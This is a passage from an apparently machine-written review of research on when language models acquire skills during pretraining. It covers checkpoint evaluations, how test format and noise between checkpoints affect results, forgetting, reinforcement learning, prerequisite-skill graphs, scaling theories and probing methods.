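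The model learned frequent words first. Its predictions resembled word frequencies around step 1,000, then the statistics of word pairs, then of longer sequences. Individual tokens' curves were similar across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Even sudden rises and falls recurred, although each run shuffled the data differently, so a jump in one skill's curve isn't necessarily due to the particular data the model had just processed.

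Progress is less orderly in school mathematics. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tests checkpoints of Pythia 12B on the MathCAMPS standards and reports the seven on which the final model scored at least 30%. After 28,000 steps, or about 59 billion tokens, the model did best on adding and subtracting within 5. At 57,000 steps it scored 37% on that standard and did similarly well on two first-grade standards, both with word problems up to 20. Around the middle of training it began to manage a sixth-grade standard on working out squares and cubes. This standard may well be easier for a language model than a long word problem for younger children, because "3²" is a short expression with a short answer.

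*LittleLearner* also reports an order that doesn't match the school curriculum. The order is much more consistent between models. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.81 in the order of skills across 45 pairs of models. Developers who want a schedule of expected skills should therefore base it on earlier models rather than schoolbooks. The early Pythia scores also need careful interpretation. The model often repeated the question at first and only later gave answers, so some of the early gain in "arithmetic" was probably the model learning to answer at all.

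### Errors that start early, and a disputed order

Manna and colleagues trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it on all 67 BLiMP classes up to step 30,800. For each class, they compared the perplexities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the first 30% of checkpoints and in the last 30%. The model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods for 34 classes and the ungrammatical ones in both periods for 24. In the remaining nine, it switched from favouring the ungrammatical sentences to favouring the grammatical ones, and no class switched the other way.

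They suspect that common word pairs mislead the model at a formative stage of training. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" occurs 649 times as often as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. Among the classes that allow a fair test, they judge from the items that this explanation fits 12 of the 14 that the model persistently got wrong and all 30 that it got right from the start.

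Those judgements come from the people who proposed the explanation, who had not yet built the word-pair model that would test it. The OPT model was also weak, less accurate than even a model that counts five-word sequences. "Persistent" therefore means persistent to the end of a short run, and longer training might have corrected many of the errors. They also added up perplexities before comparing them, so a few very improbable sentences can decide the result for a whole class. The study is still a useful warning about reading low curves, because a score well below chance means the model has learned something that favours the wrong answer, not that it has learned nothing.

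In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared when Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 learned word forms and word meanings. To test word forms, they gave each model a beginning such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." They included the full stop because "I love book" could continue as "I love book clubs". In Pythia, the preference for the right form began to grow by about 100 million tokens, within roughly the first 50 training steps. It levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, when the right form was about 30 times as probable as the wrong one. Ai2 released no Olmo 3 checkpoints early enough to show the start of this rise.

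To test meaning, the researchers compared the direction of the model's vector for a word with its direction in the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion training tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion. They conclude that models acquire word forms before meanings.

The two measures aren't really comparable, though. The first records whether the model chooses correctly, while the second records how close a vector is to its final position, and a vector can encode a word's meaning long before it stops moving. In Olmo 3 the vectors settled at about 2 trillion tokens, roughly a third of its pretraining, and 100 billion tokens is also a third of Pythia's. If meaning took a fixed amount of text to learn, Olmo 3's vectors should have settled much sooner. The similar proportions suggest that the second measure partly depends on the length of the training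 run.

### One fact in six formats

Each of these studies uses one kind of test to date when a model acquires a skill. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, examined whether this date stays the same when the test's format changes. They chose facts because the content is easy to hold constant across formats. If a model has stored a fact in one place, such as Paris being the capital of France, it should be able to use that fact in any format it has mastered.

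They took 230 facts, 46 from each of five groups: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the headquarters of companies, and the instruments that musicians play. They put each fact to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in six formats:

- plain completion ("The capital city of France is")
- filling in a blank
- an open question
- multiple choice with four options
- reversed multiple choice (which of two cities is *not* the capital)
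- judging a statement true or false

Each format had ten wordings. In the last three formats, the researchers varied the position or truth of the answer so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer. They ran all the tests on 105 checkpoints: 100 from the main stage of pretraining, spaced about 14,000 steps or 60 billion tokens apart, two from the later stages of pretraining, and three from post-training.

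Guessing helps in some formats, so the researchers rescaled the probability p of the right answer by the chance level c, using (p − c)/(1 − c). They counted a fact as known when its average rescaled score over the wordings exceeded 0.6. This threshold corresponds to a raw probability of 60% when the model writes the answer itself, 70% with four options and 80% for true or false. They counted a format as usable once the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in it.

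Write E(f, t) for the first checkpoint at which the model knows fact f in format t, E(f, other) for the first at which it knows f in any other format, and E(t) for the first at which t is usable. A single shared memory then predicts

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

Suppose the model can complete the sentence about Paris at step 85,000 and can handle the multiple-choice format from step 99,000. It should then answer the multiple-choice question about Paris correctly by step 99,000.

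Of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 gave a fair test, and the fact missed its deadline in 47.9% of those. The share was 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, it stayed near one half when the researchers moved the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8.

| Format | Usable from | Facts that arrived on time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
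| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Reversed multiple choice | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

The first four formats became usable within three checkpoints of one another, so their order is uncertain, but the last two clearly came much later. Multiple choice became usable at about 400 billion tokens, close to the point where an earlier Ai2 model of the same size began to improve on lettered MMLU questions.

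Whether a fact carried over to other formats depended heavily on the format in which the model first got it right. When that was plain completion, the fact carried over on time in 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the other format. When it was either kind of multiple choice, the rate was only 3% to 42%. That lower range excludes the true-or-false format, which the model learned so late that most facts had time to carry over.

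### Does a missed deadline mean separate memories?

Part of this asymmetry would arise even without separate memories. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 10% after "The capital city of France is", and 1% to each of three rival cities. Among those four options, Paris has 10/13 of the probability, or 77%, which would pass the multiple-choice threshold. In plain completion, the same model scores 10% and fails. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, as Elhelo and colleagues also point out. Plain completion is also harder because the sentence can continue sensibly with "a" or "located", which takes probability away from "Paris" however well the model knows the fact.

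This argument doesn't explain the failures in the other direction. Between 6% and 38% of the facts that the model could already complete were late in an easier or similar format. Some may have been only one checkpoint late, since the test treats a short delay like a permanent failure. On the other hand, the researchers excluded 175 missed deadlines because the model had meanwhile lost the fact in the other formats or could no longer use the target format reliably. This choice favors the idea of a shared memory, and the failure rate would be about 55% with those cases included.

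They also split the variation in the log-probability of right answers into parts:

log P = average + fact + format + (fact × format) + differences between wordings

The combined term in brackets should be zero if the only differences are that some facts are better known and some formats are easier. It accounted for 4% of the variation early in training, 10% at the end of the main stage and 23% in the finished model. The fact alone accounted for 35%, so much of what the model knows carries over between formats. The combined term can also grow even without separate storage, because a probability can't exceed 1 and well-known facts approach that limit first in the easy formats. The strongest evidence for partly separate storage comes from finished models. Elhelo and colleagues disabled small sets of components in these models, which damaged a fact in one format while largely sparing the same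 fact in others.

Whichever explanation is right, "the model acquired this fact at step 85,000" is incomplete without a test format and a passing threshold. It would be more useful to report both the first checkpoint at which the model passes in any format and the first at which it passes in all the usable ones. The earlier checkpoint is the one to act on when watching for dangerous knowledge, and the later one is better for deciding when to rely on the model. A test that used only reversed multiple choice would have found almost nothing for the first 60% of pretraining, even though the model was already completing many of the same facts.

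The facts in the study are short and mostly well known. Test format could have a larger or smaller effect on when a multi-step skill, such as debugging a program, shows up in training than on when a fact such as a capital city does. Until someone runs the same comparison on multi-step skills, developers have good reason to test them in several formats.

### Scores that move between checkpoints

The choice of checkpoint can also change a result. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn language. One 500-million-parameter model scored 2.93 points higher on BLiMP with the warm-up than without it at the final step, 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the difference was −0.28 points, and the warm-up was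 ahead at only two of the six. The final-step difference and the six-checkpoint average had opposite signs for half of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. This never happened for the average of ten broader benchmarks.

A longer test would hardly help, because BLiMP already has 67,000 sentence pairs, and at 80% accuracy the standard error from the choice of questions is only 0.15 points. The difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 2.02 points across checkpoints. The model was changing, and small changes in its parameters changed many close decisions at once. Some of the disagreement may be a real late effect, because only the final checkpoint of the six was taken after the learning rate (the size of the changes made at each training step) had fallen.

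The amount of noise depends on the skill, so a tester needs a separate noise estimate for each one. The effect of the warm-up varied between checkpoints by 5.7 points on the BLiMP classes that concern meaning, 1.5 on word forms and 0.9 on sentence structure. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable only if its average over the checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation. Ten of the 12 broader averages meet this criterion, but only one of the 12 grammar results does. When they repeated one comparison with three seeds, the broader gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, and the grammar difference was −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9.

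Noise of this size would rarely hide a skill that jumps from 0 to 80%. It is more of a problem for dating a skill that improves slowly. Averaging over checkpoints helps, but it can make a skill appear much later than it was acquired. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 80% and stays there, an average over six checkpoints passes 50% only at the fourth checkpoint after the change. At the spacing of the Olmo 3 study, that is a delay of about 180 billion tokens. Saving several checkpoints close together would shorten the delay, although neighbouring checkpoints share some of their noise. Averaging also smooths away real losses of a skill.

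### Forgetting

Only later checkpoints can show whether a drop in a score is lasting or temporary. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, one of the warmed-up models scored 79.2% on BLiMP after 21 billion tokens, 72.2% after 42 billion and 80.7% after 63 billion, while its average on the broader benchmarks rose throughout. Anyone who stopped at 42 billion tokens would have reported that the model was losing grammatical ability. In a run on other data, the score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between the last two tests, and there is no later checkpoint to show whether it would have recovered.

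Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by adding up the rises in a token's fitted surprisal curve. Among 269 tokens that the model forgot heavily at some point but predicted very well by the end, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits and a later recovery. Words that were hard to predict from their immediate neighbours were the most prone to this. Chang and colleagues add that higher surprisal on one word isn't always a loss, since the model may have become better at predicting what usually comes next. An emergence point doesn't capture forgetting or recovery, so a record of skills should also include when a score falls back below the threshold.

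Forgetting becomes more systematic when the training data change. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters, varying one stage of training at a time. The stages were pretraining on general web text, continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The more mathematical text a model was trained on, the worse it did on general tests. Mixing some of the original web text back in, a method known as replay, reduced this decline.

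Replay had mixed effects on mathematics. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of pure mathematics and then fine-tuned solved 19.3% of a set of school word problems. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised the score to 21.0%, but replacing 1.6 billion lowered it to 16.2%, and replacing 16 billion lowered it to 15.2%. Because only the middle amount helped, the gain could easily be noise between runs. The evidence that replay protects general skills is therefore better than the evidence for an ideal amount.

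### What reinforcement learning adds

Qi and colleagues scored their models both on a single answer and on whether at least one of 16 attempts was right. The second measure detects abilities that a single answer misses. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

When reinforcement learning was repeated on the same problems, single-answer accuracy improved until about 8 to 16 passes through the data, but the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts began to fall after four passes. Qi and colleagues conclude that this training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. If so, sampling many answers from an earlier checkpoint would reveal skills before reinforcement learning makes them reliable, giving developers advance notice.

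Their own results leave some doubt about this account. In one 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 34.5% to 45.1%. Some problems may have gone from a 1% chance of success per attempt to a 5% chance, which would fit their account, but 16 attempts are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from none. They also used small models and a single training method, and reinforcement learning on a far larger scale could behave differently.

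Qi and colleagues also found that tests on checkpoints tend to underestimate what a model could do. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lets the parameters settle, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run is saved before this happens. They compared a model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion. The two scored almost the same on general multiple-choice tests, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After both received the same brief fine-tuning, the completed model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

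This error can cause a developer to miss a dangerous skill. One remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, fine-tune it a little, and test that instead. This takes extra computing power for each checkpoint, so a developer would probably reserve it for the few skills that matter most.

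## Whether component skills come before the tasks that need them

A simpler skill may be an early sign of a larger skill that depends on it. If models always learn to multiply before they can solve word problems that involve multiplication, a model that has just learned to multiply may soon solve the word problems too. Researchers have looked for such links by comparing when skills appear across public checkpoints, and by training models on one skill to see whether they learn another faster. Component skills usually come first, but there are enough exceptions that a missing component is weak evidence that the larger skill is missing.

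### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Skill A can be a prerequisite of skill B in at least three senses:

- Logical requirement: the definition of B includes A. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" means forming "running" and putting it in capitals.
- Earlier arrival: in most training runs, A passes its threshold before B does.
- Training benefit: a model that also trains on A needs less training to learn B.

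A model may solve a task without carrying out every step that the task logically involves. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied questions such as the birth year of a book's author. Logically, this takes two steps, from title to author and from author to year. Models sometimes worked out the author first and sometimes went straight from the title to the year. They tended to skip the author when adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input was enough to reach the answer.

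Researchers can use saved checkpoints to measure whether a model acquires a component skill before a task that needs it, but not to determine whether the task came later because it depends on the skill or because it is harder. To establish that learning the skill helps the model learn the task, they need to run an experiment that changes the training data.

### The same order in ten models

The largest study of whether component skills come first is by Liu, Sun and colleagues, who propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", a stable order in which simple skills come before the tasks built from them. Their 91 tasks consist of 53 simple tasks and 38 composites. They built each composite by chaining simple tasks, so they know its components. In one composite, the model has to translate "hola" into English and reverse the letters, giving "olleh".

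The models first learned to copy a string and work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change between capital and small letters, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate, and finally to do a long tail of harder and composite tasks. With an 80% threshold, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was lowest between the largest OLMo 2 model and the smallest Pythia model in the study.

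The number of models differs within the paper. The text lists nine, which make 36 pairs, and the appendix uses those. The main table adds a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which makes ten models and 45 pairs. The appendix also compares several rules for dating a skill:

| Rule | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
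| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Even the stronger agreement under fixed thresholds comes partly from tasks that models never learned, which the researchers place together at the end of the order. If two models fail the same 20 tasks, this raises the correlation between their orders, although neither model learned any of those tasks.

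A stable order is not evidence of dependence. Models learned to capitalise letters before they learned to translate, and translation doesn't require capitals.

### How often composites came last

To test dependence more directly, Liu, Sun and colleagues checked whether each composite arrived no earlier than either of its two components. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19 the composite came before one component, and in three it came before both. If the three arrived in random order, the composite would come last in about 25 comparisons and first in about 25. Composites therefore do tend to arrive no earlier than their components, but with many exceptions.

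The paper never defines the 76 comparisons, so it is unclear which models the 54 successes come from. Each comparison must cover a composite and all its components, because a single pair can't show a composite arriving before both components. This rules out counting 76 pairs from 38 composites with two components each. Nine models with 38 composites would give 342 comparisons, and the count described in the methods section, over every combination of composite, component and model, would give about 720.

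The counting rules also favour the hypothesis. A composite that first passes at the same checkpoint as its components counts as a success, although the model may have learned the composite first, between checkpoints. A composite that a model never learns may also count as a success, because it never passes before its components. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training. If the researchers counted these as successes, and if they make up the same share of the 76 as of the 38, they account for 24 of the 54 successes. That would leave 30 successes out of 52, or 58%.

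Some of the exceptions probably reflect the tasks rather than the models. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involve finding a first letter. In the simple version, the model has to find the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it works with a single word, which may well be easier. Some composites also allow shortcuts. A model asked for the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" can take the "h" from "hello" without knowing "hola". Reversing "Afghanistan" and taking the first letter gives its last letter, so a model can skip the reversal. In such cases the model doesn't need the named component, so an exception isn't evidence against dependence in general.

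### Estimating a learning curve from the model's internals

Liu, Sun and colleagues also found that tasks which produce similar activity inside a model tend to have similar learning curves. They summarised the activity for each task in a list of numbers called a function vector. They gave the model prompts containing a few solved examples and a new input, recorded its internal activity just before the answer, and averaged the recordings over the prompts it answered correctly. For one model they used the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For the other eight, the whole activity of one layer worked better.

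They then left out one composite and estimated its learning curve from those of the other tasks. The first step is to measure how similar two tasks' vectors v are:

K(i, j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2s²)

This equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by s. A method called kernel ridge regression turns the similarities into a weight for each of the other tasks:

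w = (K + λI)⁻¹k

Here K holds the similarities among the other tasks, k holds their similarities to the missing one, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The estimate at training step t is

estimated accuracy(t) = Σ w_j × accuracy of task j at step t

Suppose two other tasks have weights of 0.6 and 0.3. If the model scores 50% and 20% on them after 200 billion tokens, the estimate for the missing task is 36%. If it scores 90% and 60% after 400 billion, the estimate rises to 72%.

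The researchers did this for the 26 composites left after removing the 12 that end in a reversed word. R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When they estimated from simple tasks alone, the average error rose in every model, by 13.5 points on average, to between 19 and 32 points. Composites therefore share something that their components lack, perhaps the difficulty of chaining any steps together.

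The error is more informative than R² here. R² in this study is a squared correlation, so it ignores a curve's height. An estimate that is always half the true accuracy would have an R² of 1. Nearly all learning curves also rise, so even the curves of unrelated tasks can be highly correlated. A good baseline would be the average of the other tasks' curves, which the function vectors would have to beat. An error of 20 points or more also makes it hard to tell when a skill passes 50% accuracy.

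The method does not forecast scores, because estimating the missing score at 400 billion tokens requires the other scores at 400 billion tokens. The function vector also depends on correct answers, so a model that can't do the task at all has no vector for it. The paper does not name the checkpoint that supplied the vectors, but it uses a single vector for a task's whole curve, so the vector must come from a checkpoint at which the model already got some answers right. Estimates for the early part of the curve therefore use information from later in training. The researchers also smoothed the curves, which mixes a little of each later score into the earlier ones.

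The abstract describes the composite tasks as never evaluated during training, but collecting correct answers for a task's vector requires testing the model on that task at least once. In practice, the method can fill in scores at checkpoints where nobody ran the test. This could save a developer computing power, but it gives no advance warning of new skills.

### Skill graphs from training experiments

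An older line of work changes the training data and measures the effect. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*, define a skill by a set of training texts: training on some of the texts must improve the model on the rest. They then draw a graph with an arrow from skill A to skill B if A helps the model learn B. For each pair, the procedure is:

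1. Train a copy of the model on B alone for a fixed number of steps, and measure its loss on B.
2. Train another copy for the same number of steps on an equal mixture of A and B, and measure its loss on B.
3. Draw an arrow from A to B if the mixture gives the lower loss.

This is a demanding test, because the mixture contains only half as much of B. Testing 91 skills this way would also take more than 4,000 training runs, even if each mixture served to test both directions. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut, in which they train on A alone and draw an arrow if the loss on B falls at all. This needs only 91 runs, but almost any training on text of a similar style could lower the loss a little.

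They found several clear benefits, mostly in small models that had already been through pretraining:

| Target skill | Skills added to the mixture | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the third variable in a chain of reasoning | The first and second variables | 35.9% fewer steps to the same loss |
| Ones digit of a sum | Tens digit | 32% fewer steps to the same loss |
| Writing questions in Spanish | Answering questions in Spanish, and both tasks in English | 4.1% lower loss |
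| Detecting the stance of a text | Judging whether two texts match | 11% lower loss |

In the addition experiment, practice with the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit, even though the ones digit can be computed without the tens. In 47 + 38, for example, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones digit. A skill graph based only on the rules of arithmetic would therefore have no arrow from the tens digit to the ones digit.

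The graphs also depend heavily on how researchers divide text into skills. Using the shortcut, Chen and colleagues found arrows between 97.4% of possible pairs when they sorted a set of instructions by type, 3.9% for legal texts sorted by source, and 42.7% for a large collection of language tasks sorted by category. When nearly every skill helps every other, the graph can't show which skills are prerequisites. Sampling the instruction types evenly lowered the loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling.

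Skill-It itself is a method for choosing training data with the help of the graph. At each round it updates the share of each skill A:

new share of A ∝ old share × exp(η × Σ (strength of the arrow A → B) × (loss on B))

The sum runs over all target skills B, and η sets how fast the shares change. Skills that help with whatever the model still does badly therefore get more of the data. Halfway through training on the chains of reasoning, average accuracy with Skill-It was 8.3 to 33.5 points higher than with other ways of choosing data. In continued training of a 3-billion-parameter model on general text, 1 billion tokens chosen by Skill-It gave better results than 3 billion drawn evenly from all sources, although all the scores were close to 64%.

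These experiments provide causal evidence that observing checkpoints can't, but they don't show that a component is necessary, because models trained only on the ones digit or the third variable also reached the target loss, though more slowly. The mixture might also help simply because it is more varied. Mixing the target with an unrelated skill would test this. If the unrelated skill helped just as much, the benefit would have little to do with the component skill.

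### Dependent, or only harder and rarer?

The main objection to inferring dependence from the order in which skills appear is that composite tasks may come later only because they are harder. Suppose a task has two steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. It gets the whole task right 49% of the time, so it passes a 50% threshold on each step but not on the whole task. To pass 50% on the whole task, it needs about 71% on each step, and to pass 80% it needs about 89%. Any task with two such steps would pass the threshold about as late, whether or not learning one step helped the model learn the other.

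Composite tasks may also be rarer in the training text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used units first. If the k-th most used unit is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the time to learn it is proportional to k^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the tenth unit takes about 25 times as long as the first. After the model has learned n units, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each unit suddenly.

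They demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the model had to determine whether the number of ones in a few specific positions of a string was odd, and some tasks appeared far more often than others. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real text. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them takes several units.

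In this theory no unit depends on another. Models trained on similar text would still learn the units in much the same order, so the correlation of 0.81 between models is to be expected whether or not skills have prerequisites. Curves of total loss are also unlikely to show whether they do. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns tasks one after another. Both predict smooth scaling, although the Domino model seems closer to published results on how loss falls with model size and training steps.

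Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add dependence between units to the theory in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They make the time to learn a unit proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the model needs the unit and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model already has. A prerequisite is a unit that lowers κ for another unit. For instance, a network that has learned to square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning x⁸ directly.

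They tested this with artificial tasks whose structure they controlled. Each child task combined the answer to a parent task with one new piece of information, so the child logically contained the parent. They then changed only how often the child came up in training:

| How often the child came up, relative to its parent | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
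| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The tasks were the same in all three cases, so frequency alone was enough to reverse the order. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, each extra level multiplied the learning time by about 1.14 after accounting for frequency. Halving a task's frequency nearly doubled its learning time. The networks were small and the data artificial, but the results are a clear counterexample to the idea that a model must learn a logical component before the task that needs it.

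For language models, researchers could first compare each composite with unrelated tasks of similar difficulty and frequency. If a model learns "RUNNING" after those tasks as reliably as it does after "running", the order is no evidence of dependence. A stronger test would remove most examples of a component from the pretraining text and see whether its composites are delayed more than other tasks of the same difficulty. The timing of a skill also varies between seeds, so researchers could check whether composites arrive late in runs where their component does. None of the studies above runs any of these tests in the ordinary pretraining of a language model.

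### How far combinations lag behind single skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls as models and training data grow, to derive how much more training a model needs to combine skills it already has. Unlike the graph in Skill-It, their skill graph connects skills to pieces of text, each of which requires a random set of skills. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. Its competence at a pair of skills is the same share for texts that require both.

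The argument works by joining texts together. If a model makes a mistake on 10% of texts, then by their estimate, making both the model and its training data ten times larger halves the avoidable part of the loss, which brings the mistakes down to about 5%. If the texts are then joined in pairs, at most about 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, the same share as for single texts before. The bound that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four.

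Ten thousand skills make about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion sets of four, so most of these combinations can't have appeared in the training text. If a model handles even a tenth of the sets of four, it must have learned to combine skills in ways that weren't in that text.

This is a minimum, so the real lag may be shorter. It also applies to most combinations rather than to any particular one, and it assumes that each text uses a random selection of skills. The theory doesn't order the basic skills, so it can't predict which one a model will learn next. For a developer tracking one composite skill, it mainly suggests that the components could appear long before the composite or only shortly before it.

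### Having the parts without the whole

Some models have all the component skills a task needs but still fail when they have to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this with soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input to give a model a new skill without changing its weights. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The researchers trained a soft prompt for each skill separately, then put two of them before the same input. Across seven models, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they ran the model twice, using the first output as the second input, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

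Training two blocks together helped mostly with those exact blocks. In two of the models, typical accuracy reached 98.0% and 95.3%, but it fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced one block with another that performed the same operation. Each replacement scored at least 90% alone, so a high score on each component doesn't guarantee that the components work together.

Skills learned in pretraining share the same parameters from the start, so they may combine much better than blocks added later. The new skills did combine well with operations the model had already practised alongside them. But skills already in a model can fail to combine. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open models examples of simple tasks in the prompt and then a task that combined them. The simple examples could make performance worse, because the models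 had trouble recognising which skills to combine and how.

The success with two runs matters for early warning because a model that can't do a composite task in one run may manage it as soon as a user or a program feeds the output of one step into the next. A tester who asks only for the final answer would conclude that the ability appeared later than it did, so dangerous composite tasks need step-by-step tests as well.

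### A small graph with one part missing

An invented example shows what an observer can infer from components. The composite task is to turn a French recipe for four people into an English shopping list for ten, in alphabetical order. Its graph has three arrows pointing to the composite, from translating ingredients, scaling quantities and sorting a list. A developer tests the components at three checkpoints:

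| Skill | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating ingredients | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Scaling quantities | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Sorting a list | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| All three, if errors are independent | 4% | 31% | 77% |

With a 50% threshold, two of the three components are present at both the first and second checkpoints. If the model needs all three, and the component tests are as hard as the steps in the recipe, its accuracy on the composite can't exceed its accuracy on sorting, the weakest component, which is 5% at the first checkpoint and 40% at the second. The weakest component's score is therefore a better predictor of composite accuracy than the number of components that have passed. Sorting and the composite both pass 50% at the third checkpoint, so a 50% threshold for sorting would give no advance warning. A 25% threshold would give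 a warning one checkpoint earlier.

The observer can infer less if the graph is based only on the order in which earlier models learned the skills. In 54 of the 76 comparisons (71%), the composite came after all its components. At that rate, a model will probably learn the shopping-list task after sorting, but about three times in ten it won't. If the arrows come from experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, practice at sorting would help the model learn the shopping-list task faster, but a model that can't sort might still learn it, though more slowly.

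The limit also fails if there is a way around the missing component. Some recipes may already list their ingredients in alphabetical order, and a model could pass on those without sorting. The observer can check this by separately scoring recipes whose ingredients are in other orders. In real use, the missing skill may not matter, because anyone with a spreadsheet can sort a list. A model with the other two components can then provide most of the help. The same is true of component tests for cyber attacks or biology. Before treating a missing component as reassuring, a developer would need to ask how easily a person or an ordinary program could supply it.

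## Reading skills from a model's internals

The tests described so far use a model's answers or the probabilities it gives them. A skill may also be detectable inside the model before it shows in any answer. For every token a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and anyone with a checkpoint can record them. In one small network, researchers found internal measures that began to change thousands of training steps before the test score did, but they could define those measures only after studying the finished network. Newer methods need less knowledge in advance, though researchers have so far used them mainly to explain training runs that had already ended.

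### Training a probe at each checkpoint

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, computes

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Here h is the activity for one word at one layer. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, and c is a learned constant. To follow the property through training, a researcher would:

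1. Mark the nouns in a set of sentences, and set some of the sentences aside.
2. Run all the sentences through a checkpoint and record h for each word.
3. Fit w and c on the first group of sentences without changing the model.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the sentences set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new probe at the next checkpoint.

The researcher has to know the right labels, but the model doesn't have to answer anything correctly, which is an advantage over the function vectors of Liu, Sun and colleagues.

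High accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. A probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb even if the model has learned nothing about verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, applies it wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Knowledge of grammar is no help on this control task. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

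selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe scores 80% and its control scores 75% at an early checkpoint, and they score 95% and 70% at a later one. The probe's accuracy has risen by 15 points, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, has risen from 5 points to 25. The rise in selectivity is better evidence that the model itself has changed.

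A high control score can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored 74.5% on random word labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real labels, even though it ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. It probably scored so high on random labels because a model's activity includes each word's identity, from which a probe can recover even a random label.

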